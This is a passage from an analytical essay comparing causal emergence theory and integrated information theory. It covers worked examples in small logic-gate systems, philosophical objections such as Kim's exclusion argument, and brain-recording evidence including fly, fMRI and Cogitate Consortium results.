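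The macro unit in Marshall and his co-workers' example is on only if both of its parts are on. If it is off, it stays off with probability 0.997, and if it is on, it turns off with probability 0.0975. Averaged over these two states, its probability of being off next is 0.547. Its selectivity on the cause side is 0.911, so its φ_s is 0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547), or 0.788. This is more than 150 times the φ_s of its parts.

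Intrinsic differentiation then limits the macro unit's φ_s. The macro unit stays off 99.7 per cent of the time, so it has almost no alternative state, and its φ_s becomes −log₂ 0.997, or about 0.004. This is now slightly lower than the 0.005 of the separate units. Their φ_s doesn't change, because their next state is less certain, so differentiation doesn't limit them.

Mayner and colleagues, who made this revision, varied p and reported that the separate units have more integrated information than the macro unit below p = 0.096 and less above it. Working through their formulas by hand gives a crossover near 0.056 instead. With either crossover, the separate units have more at p = 0.05 and the macro unit has more at p = 0.2.

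However, Mayner and colleagues kept the on/off rule that had been best under the old definition. Under the 2026 framework, the right rule is whichever gives the complex its highest φ_s, and the revision changes which rule that is. If the macro unit counts as on when at least one of its parts is on, it stays off with probability 0.9025, which leaves differentiation of 0.148. Its specification is slightly higher, so differentiation sets its φ_s at 0.148. This is the best score of the fourteen possible rules at p = 0.05, and the macroscale still scores higher than the separate units, by a factor of almost thirty.

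The four-unit example behaves the same way. Under the published rule, differentiation cuts the score of its two macro units from 1.004 to about 0.020, below the 0.044 that a pair of single units reaches. If each macro unit instead counts as on when either of its parts is on, the score after differentiation is about 0.21. That is still about five times the score of the single-unit pair, compared with more than twenty times before differentiation.

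Which scale has the highest φ_s also depends on the system's state, and the figures given so far for the two-unit and four-unit systems are for states in which every unit is off. When both units of the small system are on, each stays on only because the other is on too, so cutting the connections between them greatly disrupts the system. Under the 2023 definitions, the pair of micro units then has a φ_s of 1.67 and the macro unit has a φ_s of 0.90. The same two units would therefore form one macro unit at some times and a pair of micro units at others, as they switched on and off.

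At p = 0.05, the different rules choose these descriptions:

| Rule | Winning description |
|---|---|
| Highest EI (2013) | None, one or both on |
| Highest score in Causal Emergence 2.0, strict consistency | None, one or both on |
| Highest score in Causal Emergence 2.0, approximate consistency | Both on, or not |
| Largest single contribution in Causal Emergence 2.0 | Four states |
| IIT 4.0, both units off | Both on, or not |
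| IIT 4.0, both units on | Four states |
| IIT with differentiation, both units off, published on/off rule | Four states |
| IIT with differentiation, both units off, best on/off rule | At least one on, or none |

If experience followed these rules, going from no units on to one unit on would change the experience under some of them but not others, even though the transition table is the same in every row. IIT's claim that there is a single definite grain holds for each version of the theory in each state, but changing the formula without changing the axioms was enough to change the grain.

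With both units off, IIT's 2023 definitions and the 2025 causal emergence score gave the highest score to the same two-state description, for related reasons, because it has the cleanest causal relations. The two measures stopped agreeing when IIT's proponents decided that overly clean causal relations should count against a description.

### What small systems leave open

These simulations prove that a macroscale can score higher than the microscale on each measure, but they give little evidence of how often it does. In most of the examples, the researchers chose the connections with a macroscale in mind, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why they expected their groupings to work. The main exception is the yeast model, in which more than 99 per cent of the macroscales scored zero.

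Several of the older results also depend on definitions that IIT has since changed. The six-unit ring, the XOR network, the NOR network and the yeast model are all deterministic. Under the current definitions, which include intrinsic differentiation, none of them has a φ_s above zero at any scale, so none contains a complex. They still illustrate how boxing increases integration, but they are no longer examples of a conscious macroscale, even for someone who accepts IIT.

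Each simulation's designers chose its smallest units. The two-unit system has no smaller parts, but a neuron has ion channels and molecules, so a peak at the scale of neurons would have to exceed the values at those smaller scales too. The simulations also assume a complete table of transition probabilities that never changes, whereas a brain's table is unknown and changes with learning. In the two-unit system, a difference of one percentage point in a connection determines whether the pair can be a unit, which suggests that any guess about a brain's units may be rough.

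System size may also matter. A network with few units has few ways to combine integration with many alternatives, and IIT's proponents expect larger systems to do this better through units nested inside units. This is a conjecture, and exact calculation isn't yet feasible for systems large enough to test it. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, started from the demonstrations in logic gates and looked for the same effect in recordings from animals.

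Simulations of this kind can reveal an exact disagreement between the measures, such as three states under EI and two under IIT, but they can't show which measure tracks experience. Two logic gates can't report what they feel, and nobody has an independent reason to think they feel anything.

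## Arguments for and against the two rules

Causal emergence and IIT both assume that something large, such as a group of neurons, can be a cause in its own right. The best-known objection is Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument, which motivated the 2013 rule that causation happens at only one level.

Suppose someone decides to raise a hand, and the hand goes up. The decision couldn't have been different unless something in the person's neurons had been different too. But the state of the neurons is enough to produce their next state, which makes the muscles contract. Events rarely have two complete causes at once, as a death does when bullets from two assassins arrive together. So if the neurons were a complete cause of the movement, the decision didn't cause it. The same argument applies to the neurons and the molecules that make them up. It then seems that only things at the finest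 scale of physics cause anything, and that psychology and economics study things that have no effects.

### Two answers to Kim

Hoel replies that predicting an event from the microscale is different from finding its cause there. When a signal reaches a neuron, thermal motion makes the exact exchange of ions across the membrane unpredictable. The signal may well be sufficient for the neuron to fire even though it isn't sufficient for any particular exchange, and an account that mentioned only ions would leave this out. The 2025 theory attributes causation to both scales, so nobody has to choose between them.

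A follower of Kim can object that the signal is only part of the microscale cause. The signal and the state of every ion together fix the probability of each exchange, and therefore the probability that the neuron fires. Hoel's answer works only if a cause has to be necessary for its effect as well as sufficient. People ordinarily judge causes the way Hoel does here, as his thermostat example shows. But they may be judging which explanations are good, whereas Kim asked what produces the effect.

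Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, keep Kim's exclusion but reverse its direction. In their view, only things that exist in their own right can cause anything, and only complexes exist in their own right. If a person's complex consists of minicolumns, the single neurons inside them don't exist in addition to the complex, so they can't be rival causes of the raised hand.

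A scientist could still predict the movement from the neurons. To separate prediction from causation, Tononi and colleagues describe two identical rows of dominoes that start falling together. A falling domino in one row predicts the next fall in both rows, but it causes only the fall in its own row. They apply the same distinction to mental life, where they say that problems belong to the person and not to the person's neurons.

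This answer has counterintuitive consequences. When a rock rolls down a hill into an empty car, neither the rock nor the car is a complex, so Tononi and colleagues call the crash "a case of dust causing dust". They also hold that during dreamless sleep a person's body exists only for someone else who observes it. A reader who accepts that existing in one's own right means having the highest φ_s can reject Kim's argument, but Kim gave no reason to accept that.

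### Does the macroscale carry more information?

Critics of causal emergence mostly accept the calculations but dispute what the gain in effective information (EI) means. In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the gain a normalisation issue. He argued that it appears because the experimenter weights all microstates equally in one calculation and all macrostates equally in the other.

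In the four-state system, A, B and C lead to one another at random and D leads to itself. If each microstate has a weight of a quarter, the macrostate "A, B or C" has a weight of three quarters. Suppose the experimenter keeps these weights for the macroscale. The uncertainty about the next macrostate is then 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4, or 0.81 bits, and knowing the present macrostate removes all of it. The macroscale therefore has an EI of 0.81 bits, exactly the same as the microscale. Using the macroscale's own weights at both scales also produces a tie:

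| Weights | EI of the four states | EI of the two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter for each microstate | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A half for each macrostate | 1 | 1 |

The gain of 0.19 bits is the difference between the top-left and bottom-right entries of the table. Within a row, no system could show a gain. Because the microstate determines the macrostate, the macroscale can never carry more information about what comes next. Aaronson is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched, but he objects to the suggestion that such statements are a problem for reductionism.

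A worked example supports Hoel's reply about the atoms in a light switch, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*. Suppose the switch's "up" position corresponds to three times as many arrangements of atoms as "down" does. Aaronson's weights would put the switch up three quarters of the time, and its EI would fall from 1 bit to 0.81, even though it works perfectly. Medical researchers likewise randomise patients between treatments, not between arrangements of molecules. Hoel also pointed out that some macroscales leave out part of the system. If the microscale had to use the same interventions, it would have to leave out that part too, and it would no longer be the microscale.

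These are good reasons for giving states equal weight when measuring one scale. But they don't show that the difference between two scales' scores is causal power that the microscale lacks. The four-state description also reaches 1 bit when the interventions on it follow the macroscale's proportions. Hoel accepts that nobody has proved EI to be the only right measure of causation, and he considers this a stronger criticism than Aaronson's.

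Aaronson's objection is less damaging to IIT, even though IIT also weights states equally at each scale. φ_s measures what a system loses when it is cut, and grouping units changes which connections a cut can sever, so the microscale has no guaranteed advantage. In the two-unit system with both units off and p = 0.05, weighting the two macrostates by the number of microstates in each lowers the macro unit's score under the 2023 definitions from 0.788 ibits to about 0.36. That is still about seventy times the score of the separate units. With intrinsic differentiation and the best on/off rule, the score falls only from 0.148 to 0.142.

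### A dozen other measures

If EI is a questionable measure, other measures of causation might show no emergence. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tested more than a dozen of them, including measures based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, the psychologist Patricia Cheng and Judea Pearl. Their model system had 16 states in two groups of eight and always jumped from one group to the other, so it alternated perfectly at the macroscale, however noisy or degenerate the jumps between individual states were.

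Comolatti and Hoel also tried three ways of weighting the interventions: equally, by how often the system visits each state when left alone, and locally, which means trying only states close to the present one. They prefer local weights because equal weights can give absurd results. For example, if a friend forgets to water a plant and it dies, equal weights would make the Queen of England's failure to water it just as much a cause as the friend's.

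Every measure except average EI with the observed weights showed causal emergence under some conditions, mostly when the microscale was noisy or degenerate. That exception is the case closest to Aaronson's objection. Comolatti and Hoel answer that EI with observed weights is mutual information, whose value depends on how varied the observed states are.

That is a fair criticism of observed weights, but Aaronson asked only that the weights at the two scales match. An experimenter can impose the four microstates equally often, give each macrostate the combined weight of its microstates, and find no gain at the macroscale, all without using observed weights. Jansma and Hoel object that the experimenter would then be intervening only at the microscale and observing the macroscale. They assume that each scale needs its own interventions, which is the point in dispute.

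The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Comolatti and Hoel themselves show that nearly all of them combine sufficiency and necessity, so the dozen measures are not independent. The model's macroscale was also designed to be perfect. The published version, *Consilience in Causation*, adds networks of noisy logic gates whose macroscale is not perfect, and most of the measures still show some emergence there.

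The 2025 theory goes further, because its score can be higher at the macroscale even when both scales use observed weights. In the four-state system with weights of three quarters and one quarter, the macroscale has a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0.19. Its score is 0.81, against 0.41 for the microscale. So Hoel is right that this gain doesn't depend on changing the weights. But both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The score roughly doubles because 0.81 bits is a larger share of the 1 bit that two states could carry than of the 2 bits that four states could. A reductionist could accept this without changing their position.

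### What does a macroscale intervention do?

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise a different problem, which is that an intervention on a macrostate can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL. If the two have different effects on the heart, the result of raising total cholesterol depends on the mixture. Hoel's theory removes the ambiguity by averaging over all the microstates equally, which Eberhardt and Lee call ad hoc. If one microstate kills a caged animal and another in the same macrostate leaves it alive, the average is a half-dead animal, which neither microstate produces.

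Choosing the scale with the highest EI does not prevent such mixtures. One of their examples has three states:

| State imposed | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Eberhardt and Lee's example, the 2013 theory merges two states when that causes ambiguity and keeps them apart when it doesn't. EI is 0.6787 bits for the three states and 0.6788 when states 1 and 2 form one macrostate, so the theory merges them, even though state 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3. Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. States 1 and 2 are now equally likely to lead to state 3, so merging them no longer blurs anything that the macroscale describes. But EI is 0.761 bits for the three states and 0.758 after merging, so the theory keeps them apart.

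Their other main example concerns time. A system moves from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The probabilities from state 2 are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and those from state 3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.28 to 0.31 bits over a single step, but lowers it from 0.052 to 0.049 bits over two steps. A researcher who chooses the grouping with the highest EI over one step, and then looks two steps ahead, therefore ends up with two states, while one who looks two steps ahead before choosing keeps all three. A defender could respond by searching all groupings and time steps together, but a researcher whose instruments are too slow to record single steps would still pick the wrong scale.

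Jansma and Hoel say that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply to Causal Emergence 2.0, and they are partly right on these examples. In the second system, the 2025 score favours the two-state description whether it is computed over one step or two. In the first, the score favours merging in both versions. Hoel's consistency check then rejects the merger in the original version, where it blurs a difference, and accepts it in the altered one, which is close to what Eberhardt and Lee wanted. However, Jansma and Hoel dropped the consistency check, so the ambiguous grouping gets credit again. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* supports keeping a condition of this sort, because its framework treats a rise in EI as evidence of emergence only if a fixed mapping turns the microscale's dynamics into the macroscale's.

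The 2025 changes don't resolve another of Eberhardt and Lee's objections. The highest EI shows what a system could do if something set its macrostates equally often, just as a telephone line's capacity is the most it could carry, which an inexperienced sender may not reach. Whether anything in a living brain sets macrostates equally often is an empirical question.

Another proposal is to group causes only when their effects are nearly the same, and to let the grouping depend on the effect of interest. A goalkeeper who only wants to know whether a penalty will go left or right can use a coarse description of the kick, while someone who wants to know where the ball will land needs a fine one. This is sensible for causal modelling, but it doesn't help locate consciousness, because a brain would have a different best scale for each effect that someone asks about.

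### Power or explanation?

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst doubts that Hoel's gain is causal or emergent in the sense relevant to Kim's argument. EI measures how reliably interventions lead to known results. Dewhurst argues that it therefore measures how well a description supports causal explanation, not causal power. Nobody can set a group of ten neurons to "six active" without setting particular neurons, so every macroscale intervention is also a microscale intervention. If the macroscale had extra power, some matching change should appear among the neurons, and none does.

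Dewhurst still thinks that Hoel has found something valuable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "real patterns" for regularities that let people describe and predict a system without listing its every detail. Whether such a pattern exists is an objective matter, and Dewhurst reads effective information (EI) as a way of finding the best one. But in his view, when a scientist moves from neurons to groups of neurons, only the description changes.

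The survey of other measures doesn't answer his objection, since all the measures depend on comparing what follows from different causes, and he could object to each for the same reason. The objection matters more for consciousness than for most sciences. An economist can choose a scale because it gives useful explanations, but the scale at which a pain is felt doesn't depend on which scale is most useful for explaining it.

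### Why only one winner?

IIT avoids some of these problems, but its exclusion postulate, which Hoel describes as perhaps its most controversial, creates another. Suppose the minicolumns in someone's cortex have a slightly higher φ_s than the single neurons, until one synapse weakens and reverses the order. The neurons would fire almost exactly as before, and the person would talk and behave the same way, but the units of their experience would change abruptly from minicolumns to neurons.

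The amount of consciousness could also jump, since two candidates with equal φ_s need not have equal Φ. If IIT's rule for tied sets of units also applies to tied scales, it would exclude both candidates at the exact point of a tie.

A supporter can answer that water also freezes abruptly, and that the winning scale in a real brain may lead the others by a wide margin. Nobody can calculate that margin, and in the two-unit system the winning scale under the 2023 definitions changed whenever both units switched on or off, so changes of scale need not be rare.

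Exclusion can also remove experience from a system while its parts go on interacting. X and Y, the two units that copy each other imperfectly, form a complex. If an engineer connected them to a larger network with a higher φ_s, the pair would stop being a complex, even if they still copied each other. This fits badly with IIT's axiom that experience exists for the one who has it, because whether the pair has an experience depends on its surroundings.

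Tononi and colleagues answer that excluded systems still have a kind of existence. A human body holds together far better than an arbitrary collection such as "my ears plus my shoes", and its φ_s is probably higher than that of most similar sets. But a smaller set inside the skull has a much higher φ_s, so the body exists only extrinsically, for an observer. They add that a system doesn't have to compare itself with its rivals to exist. That is true, but the complaint was that a theorist has to make that comparison to say whether the system exists.

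### The case for the maximum

IIT's proponents have defended exclusion in two ways. One, given by Tononi and Koch (2014) in *Consciousness*, appeals to causation. They argued that if a mechanism had effects at a fine timescale and further effects at a coarser one, a theorist would count the difference it makes more than once. This is Kim's reasoning, except that they assign the effects to the more irreducible scale instead of the finer one.

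Avoiding double counting doesn't require choosing a single scale, however. A forest weighs as much as its trees, and people avoid counting that weight twice without denying that either exists. Causal Emergence 2.0 similarly tries to give each scale its own credit. The credits don't yet add up properly, but the approach shows that exclusion has an alternative.

The later defence starts from the principle of maximal existence, that what exists is what exists the most. Tononi and colleagues combine it with the older philosophical principles that there must be a sufficient reason for an entity to have one border rather than another, and that two things with all the same properties are one thing. They conclude that a unit can contribute its causal power to only one entity at one scale. They call this "no free existence" and compare it to the conservation laws of physics.

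The argument makes the maximum less arbitrary than, say, the second-highest value. If φ_s measures how much something exists as one thing, then existence itself is the reason to pick the maximum. But someone who doubts that φ_s measures existence has no reason to accept the choice. The 2025 change to the formula strengthens this doubt, because it can change which scale has the highest φ_s while the axioms stay the same.

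The axiom also doesn't imply the rule against overlap. A person can tell that their own experience is definite, but not that no other experience overlaps with it in the same brain, because they would have no access to that other experience. The rule therefore comes from the principles about existence, not from experience.

One could also keep IIT's mathematics but change its philosophy. An emergentist could say that neurons and bodies fully exist, and that a conscious whole arises in addition to them wherever φ_s reaches a maximum. This avoids the strange claims about rocks and sleeping bodies. But Kim's question then applies again, because the neurons can again be complete causes. The rule that consciousness arises at the maximum also becomes a brute law of nature, which the emergentist has to support with evidence. Tononi and colleagues reject this reading and say that their view leaves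 no room for emergence.

Dewhurst mentions the philosopher Owen's suggestion that IIT supports hylomorphism, the view, going back to Aristotle, that a thing is matter organised by a form. In many versions, the parts of a living thing get their nature from the whole, so a hand cut off from a body is no longer really a hand. This view suits exclusion better than emergentism does, because it gives each body of matter a single governing form. But it doesn't explain why φ_s should be the measure of form.

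### Does strong causation suggest experience?

Even if a method could perfectly identify the strongest causes, we would still need a reason to expect experience there. A light switch that always works has an effectiveness of 1, the highest possible score in Causal Emergence 2.0, but nobody takes this score as evidence that the switch has experiences.

IIT's proponents don't infer experience from strong causation alone. A rock that wrecks a car has a strong effect on the car, but IIT measures how irreducibly a system affects itself. Since 2025, near-perfect reliability has even counted against a system in IIT. Tononi and colleagues do expect more conscious entities to be stronger causes, because they built their measure of causal strength from the same postulates as Φ. The match is therefore not independent evidence that causation and experience go together.

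The best reason for a link comes from Kim's problem. People say they are in pain, and it would be very odd if the pain had no part in causing them to say it. Experience should therefore belong to a scale that makes some causal contribution. Dewhurst thinks this concern plausibly explains part of the interest in causal emergence. But the requirement only rules out scales that contribute nothing. In the four-state system, all three scales on the 2025 theory's path meet it, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the one that contributes most.

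### If physics is deterministic

Comolatti and Hoel accept that the microscale usually wins in deterministic systems where no two states lead to the same one. Many basic equations of physics describe such systems. The main exception is quantum measurement, whose results appear random, and physicists disagree about whether that randomness is fundamental.

A small extension of the four-state system shows that causal emergence can disappear once a hidden cause of the system's randomness is included. Suppose a three-position wheel outside the system turns by one position at every step. At its first position, A, B and C stay as they are. At the second, A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, and at the third, each moves two places round the same cycle. D never changes. The system and the wheel together have 12 states, and each leads to one state that no other leads to. Their EI is log₂ 12, or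 3.58 bits, which is the maximum, so no grouping can raise it. An experimenter who doesn't know about the wheel and intervenes at random moments will still record the original four-state table, with its 0.19 bits of causal emergence.

The emergence therefore exists only for someone who leaves out the wheel. Hoel also answers that even tiny amounts of true randomness can grow large in chaotic systems, and that a model of the whole universe leaves nobody outside to intervene, so the idea of causation would disappear along with emergence. This is a reasonable defence of causal emergence as a tool for science. But causal emergence would have a problem as a theory of consciousness, because whether a creature's experience belongs to its neurons or to groups of them shouldn't depend on what a scientist leaves out of a model.

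IIT, by contrast, calculates effects with everything outside the system fixed at its current state, so the wheel has a definite position and each of the four states has only one possible successor. Under the 2025 definitions this leaves no intrinsic differentiation, so φ_s is zero whether or not anyone knows about the wheel.

Tononi and colleagues therefore accept that some randomness must exist at the finest scale, because in their view nothing could exist in its own right without it. They don't need it for free will, since they think a choice can be both free and predictable. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic and match the standard theory's experimental predictions. If one of them is true, the 2025 version of IIT implies that nobody has ever had an experience, which contradicts IIT's first axiom. A supporter of this version therefore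 has to conclude, from the existence of experience, that all such interpretations are false.

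## Evidence from brain recordings and experiments

Nobody can set a living brain to each of its possible states in turn, so the transition table that both theories need is unavailable. Researchers who look for a preferred scale in brains instead record activity, count which states follow which, and build a small table from the counts. This replaces intervention with observation and limits the search to scales that the recording equipment can pick up.

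### A search for the timescale in fruit flies

Leung and Tsuchiya used recordings from 13 fruit flies, both awake and under anaesthetic. A row of electrodes across each brain gave 15 channels of local field potentials, which are voltages that sum the activity of many neurons near an electrode. Because this signal already combines many neurons, Leung and Tsuchiya varied only the timescale. They expected Φ to peak at the timescale of experience, which in people is probably tens of milliseconds.

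The researchers counted a channel as "on" when its voltage was above its median and "off" otherwise. They calculated Φ using the third version of IIT. Because this takes a lot of computation, they treated each of the 105 pairs of channels as a separate system. They defined timescale in two ways. In skipping, they compared a pair's present state with its state some milliseconds later and ignored everything in between. In downsampling, they averaged the voltage over blocks of time and compared each block with the next.

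To check the method, they simulated two channels that affect each other only after a delay of ten time steps. Φ was highest at ten steps with both definitions, as it should have been. The flies gave a less tidy result:

| Quantity | Skipping | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Φ awake | Highest at the shortest delays | Highest for the longest blocks |
| Φ under anaesthetic | Lower, with the same trend | Lower, with the same trend |
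| Ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ | Peaks at about 5 milliseconds | Highest for the shortest blocks |

Raw Φ never peaked at an intermediate timescale. Leung and Tsuchiya used the ratio because raw Φ showed the same trends in unconscious flies, which suggested that something other than consciousness produced them. For example, longer timescales leave fewer transitions to count, and sparse counts push the estimated probabilities towards 0 or 1. Dividing by the anaesthetised values might cancel such effects.

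According to IIT, however, the conscious system is at the timescale where its own integrated information is highest, whatever its value under anaesthetic, so the theory does not use this ratio. The peak in the ratio is also shallow. The fitted coefficients imply that the ratio is about 6 per cent higher at 5 milliseconds than at 1 millisecond if the analysis used natural logarithms, or 13 per cent higher if it used base 10. Leung and Tsuchiya put the peak between 8 and 16 milliseconds by eye.

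The 5-millisecond peak is slightly longer than the few milliseconds a signal takes to travel between connected neurons. It is shorter than the 18 milliseconds a flash, or about 57 flashes a second, at which a fly's eye stops registering flicker. The flicker figure comes from electrical recordings of the eye, so it may not match what a fly can perceive. The peak could simply reflect how fast neurons signal one another.

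Two more simulations tested whether a real peak could be hidden. When the delay varied between nine and eleven steps, Φ still peaked at ten, but with skipping its height fell from about 0.13 to 0.025. When a third channel influenced the other two but was left out of the calculation, the peak stayed in place but shrank about tenfold with both methods. A fly's brain has far more varied delays and far more unrecorded influences than either simulation. Models of field potentials in monkeys use 50 to 100 milliseconds of past activity, so no single delay stands out.

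The 2025 change to IIT, which added a requirement for intrinsic differentiation, would probably alter the result. A channel whose voltage is above its median will usually still be above it a millisecond later, so its next state is nearly certain. The new requirement would therefore lower the score at the shortest delays and might create the peak that raw Φ lacked. But that peak would come largely from the added term, so it would be weak evidence unless it also matched an independent measurement of how finely flies perceive time.

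### Effective information in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, typically every second or two, in small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to compress these signals into a few numbers and accurately predict the next scan from them, while making the effective information (EI) of the compressed description as high as possible. Hoel's 2013 theory also maximises EI, but the 2023 study estimated it from recordings rather than interventions.

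The network needed only one number to describe the brain activity of people watching the same film clip. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes scans of 50 people at rest, for which the network needed seven numbers and the most heavily weighted signals came from many parts of the brain.

These results fit badly with the claim that experience belongs to the description with the highest EI. If that were true, people's experience would vary along one dimension while they watched a film and along seven while they rested, yet watching a film hardly seems the poorer experience. The single dimension probably arises because a shared film drives everyone's brain in a similar way, so one number can track much of the activity.

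Noise makes the results harder to interpret. In the simulations described in the survey, coarse-graining could remove noise that affected only the measurements, but not noise in the underlying process. Head movements, breathing and the scanner all add noise to fMRI recordings. A gain in EI may therefore come from removing measurement noise, and the gain alone doesn't show how much of it reflects the brain's own activity.

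Hoel gives the brain as a prominent example of a system that seems to work across scales, from neurons through minicolumns to whole regions. The fMRI studies can't test this, because even their finest description is far coarser than a minicolumn.

In 2025, Wang, Rong and colleagues imaged activity across the surface of the mouse cortex at close to single-cell resolution and trained a model to find causal variables at several scales. In awake mice, a single variable at the top scale accounted for most of the causal power, but lower scales also contributed substantially. That pattern fits Hoel's 2025 theory better than his 2013 theory, but we can't tell from it whether the mouse's experience belongs to the top variable, to all the contributing scales or to none of them.

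### Emergence as synergy

Most studies of emergence and consciousness in human brains use a different definition of emergence. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work behind it, which starts from the ways two sources can carry information. If you close one eye, you can still see colour, so the two eyes carry that information redundantly. But you lose the depth perception that comes from the difference between the two eyes' views, because that information is synergistic, meaning it is available only from both eyes together.

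On this definition, a large-scale feature of a system is causally emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single part can. Mediano and his colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a system can have such features only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future.

Two small systems, each with two units that can be on or off, show how much this differs from Hoel's idea. In the parity system, an even number of active units stays even and an odd number stays odd, but the next state is otherwise random. In the copying system, one unit always keeps its state and the other is random.

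| Measure | Parity system | Copying system |
|---|---|---|
| EI of the four states | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| EI of the best two-state description | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Causal Emergence 2.0 score, four states then two | 0.5, then 1 | 0.5, then 1 |
| Synergistic information about the next state | 1 bit | 0 |

In both systems, the four states fall into two groups, and each state leads at random to a member of its own group. Hoel's measures use only the transition table, so they can't distinguish the systems. The synergy measure can, because predicting anything about the parity system requires knowing both units, whereas knowing one unit of the copying system is enough to predict everything that can be predicted.

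Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on how a researcher divides the system into parts, and they defend this as appropriate for a theory about wholes and parts. Because the researcher has to choose the parts first, the measure can't be used to choose between neurons and minicolumns. Synergy is more directly relevant to integration, IIT's term for a whole being more than its parts.

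With this method, researchers have found that in recordings from macaques reaching for objects, the brain signal that predicts the position of the hand was an emergent feature. In human fMRI, synergy is strongest in the association areas of the cortex, which combine different kinds of information, while the information in sensory and motor areas is mostly redundant. Synergy also makes up a larger share of the total information in human brains than in macaque brains.

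Some of these studies concern consciousness directly. *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome* compares fMRI scans of 18 healthy people with scans of 21 patients who had long-term disorders of consciousness after brain injury. Ten of the patients were awake but unresponsive, and 11 were minimally conscious, meaning they occasionally showed signs of awareness. The patients had a lower capacity for emergence. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) reports a related loss of integrated information in patients with brain injuries and in people under general anaesthetic. The anaesthetised people regained it when they recovered.

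The results under anaesthetic are more useful for linking integration to consciousness, because they compare the same brain in different states and don't involve permanent injury. But the human studies mostly calculate synergy between pairs of brain regions, since nobody has an efficient way to calculate it for larger groups. They are also observational, so "causal" here normally means "predictive". A drop in synergy between regions could accompany unconsciousness whether experience occurs at the scale of regions, minicolumns or neurons.

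The results depend on the formula as well as the data. An older practical measure of integrated information, from 2008, takes what the whole system predicts about its future and subtracts what the parts predict separately. If two units always match and never change, the whole predicts 1 bit and each part also predicts 1 bit, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. Integration cannot sensibly be negative, and the error arises because the formula subtracts redundant information twice. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) reports the same problem in real recordings. Under anaesthesia, the 2008 measure stayed the same in humans and macaques and rose in mice and marmosets. Using a revised measure that adds the redundancy back, the study links loss of consciousness across these species to a breakdown of integration.

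### The Cogitate test

The largest experiment on IIT so far compared it with global neuronal workspace theory. Workspace theorists hold that a person becomes conscious of something when a network of neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. IIT's proponents expect the complex to lie mostly in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers, agreed on the predictions and the criteria for failure before collecting the main results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

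The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few target pictures, and the researchers mostly analysed brain responses to the pictures that participants had no reason to look for. fMRI was used for 120 participants and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head, for 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

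| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mostly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both places, orientation almost only at the back |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded only when the picture appeared |
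| Which areas synchronise? | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

In the epilepsy patients, a program that used activity at the back of the cortex could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy, against about 70 per cent for prefrontal activity. As IIT's proponents had predicted, adding prefrontal activity didn't improve the accuracy. They had also expected sites at the back of the cortex to track how long the picture lasted, but only 25 of 657 electrodes there did. Of the 53 face-selective electrodes, 8 did. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still on the screen.

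The strongest evidence against IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony between early and later visual areas. The synchrony that was found lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at lower frequencies than the theory's supporters had predicted. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's proponents accept that the prediction failed, but say the other results support their view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness.

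None of this bears on scale. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test, so they tested its supporters' predictions about where in the brain consciousness is found. The link between Φ and the back of the cortex rests on an argument about anatomy, since nobody has calculated Φ for the back or the front. A supporter could change the predicted location without changing the theory's formulas. The electrodes and scanners also sum the activity of many neurons, so versions of IIT with neurons or minicolumns as units would have made the same predictions. Even the shortest picture was shown for about 17 times as long as the 30 milliseconds that some IIT researchers suggest for one update of a conscious system.

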